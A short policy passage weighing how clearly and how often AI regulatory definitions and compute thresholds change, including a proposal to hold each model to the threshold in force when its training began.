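A definition that is slow to change can still be unclear. The EU's definition of an AI system has not changed since 2024, and banks still don't know whether it covers a manual scorecard. A threshold such as 10^26 operations could change every year and still give each developer a clear answer. FRONTIER's rule that the numbers can only rise gives small firms considerable certainty, but it would prevent officials from responding to strong models that need less compute.

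Developers have the most to lose if the threshold changes during a training run. A legislature could let an agency revise the threshold every year but hold each model to the one in force when its training began. Some developers would then start runs early to avoid a lower threshold, so the agency would miss a few models for a while. That delay would probably still be shorter than the wait for a new statute.
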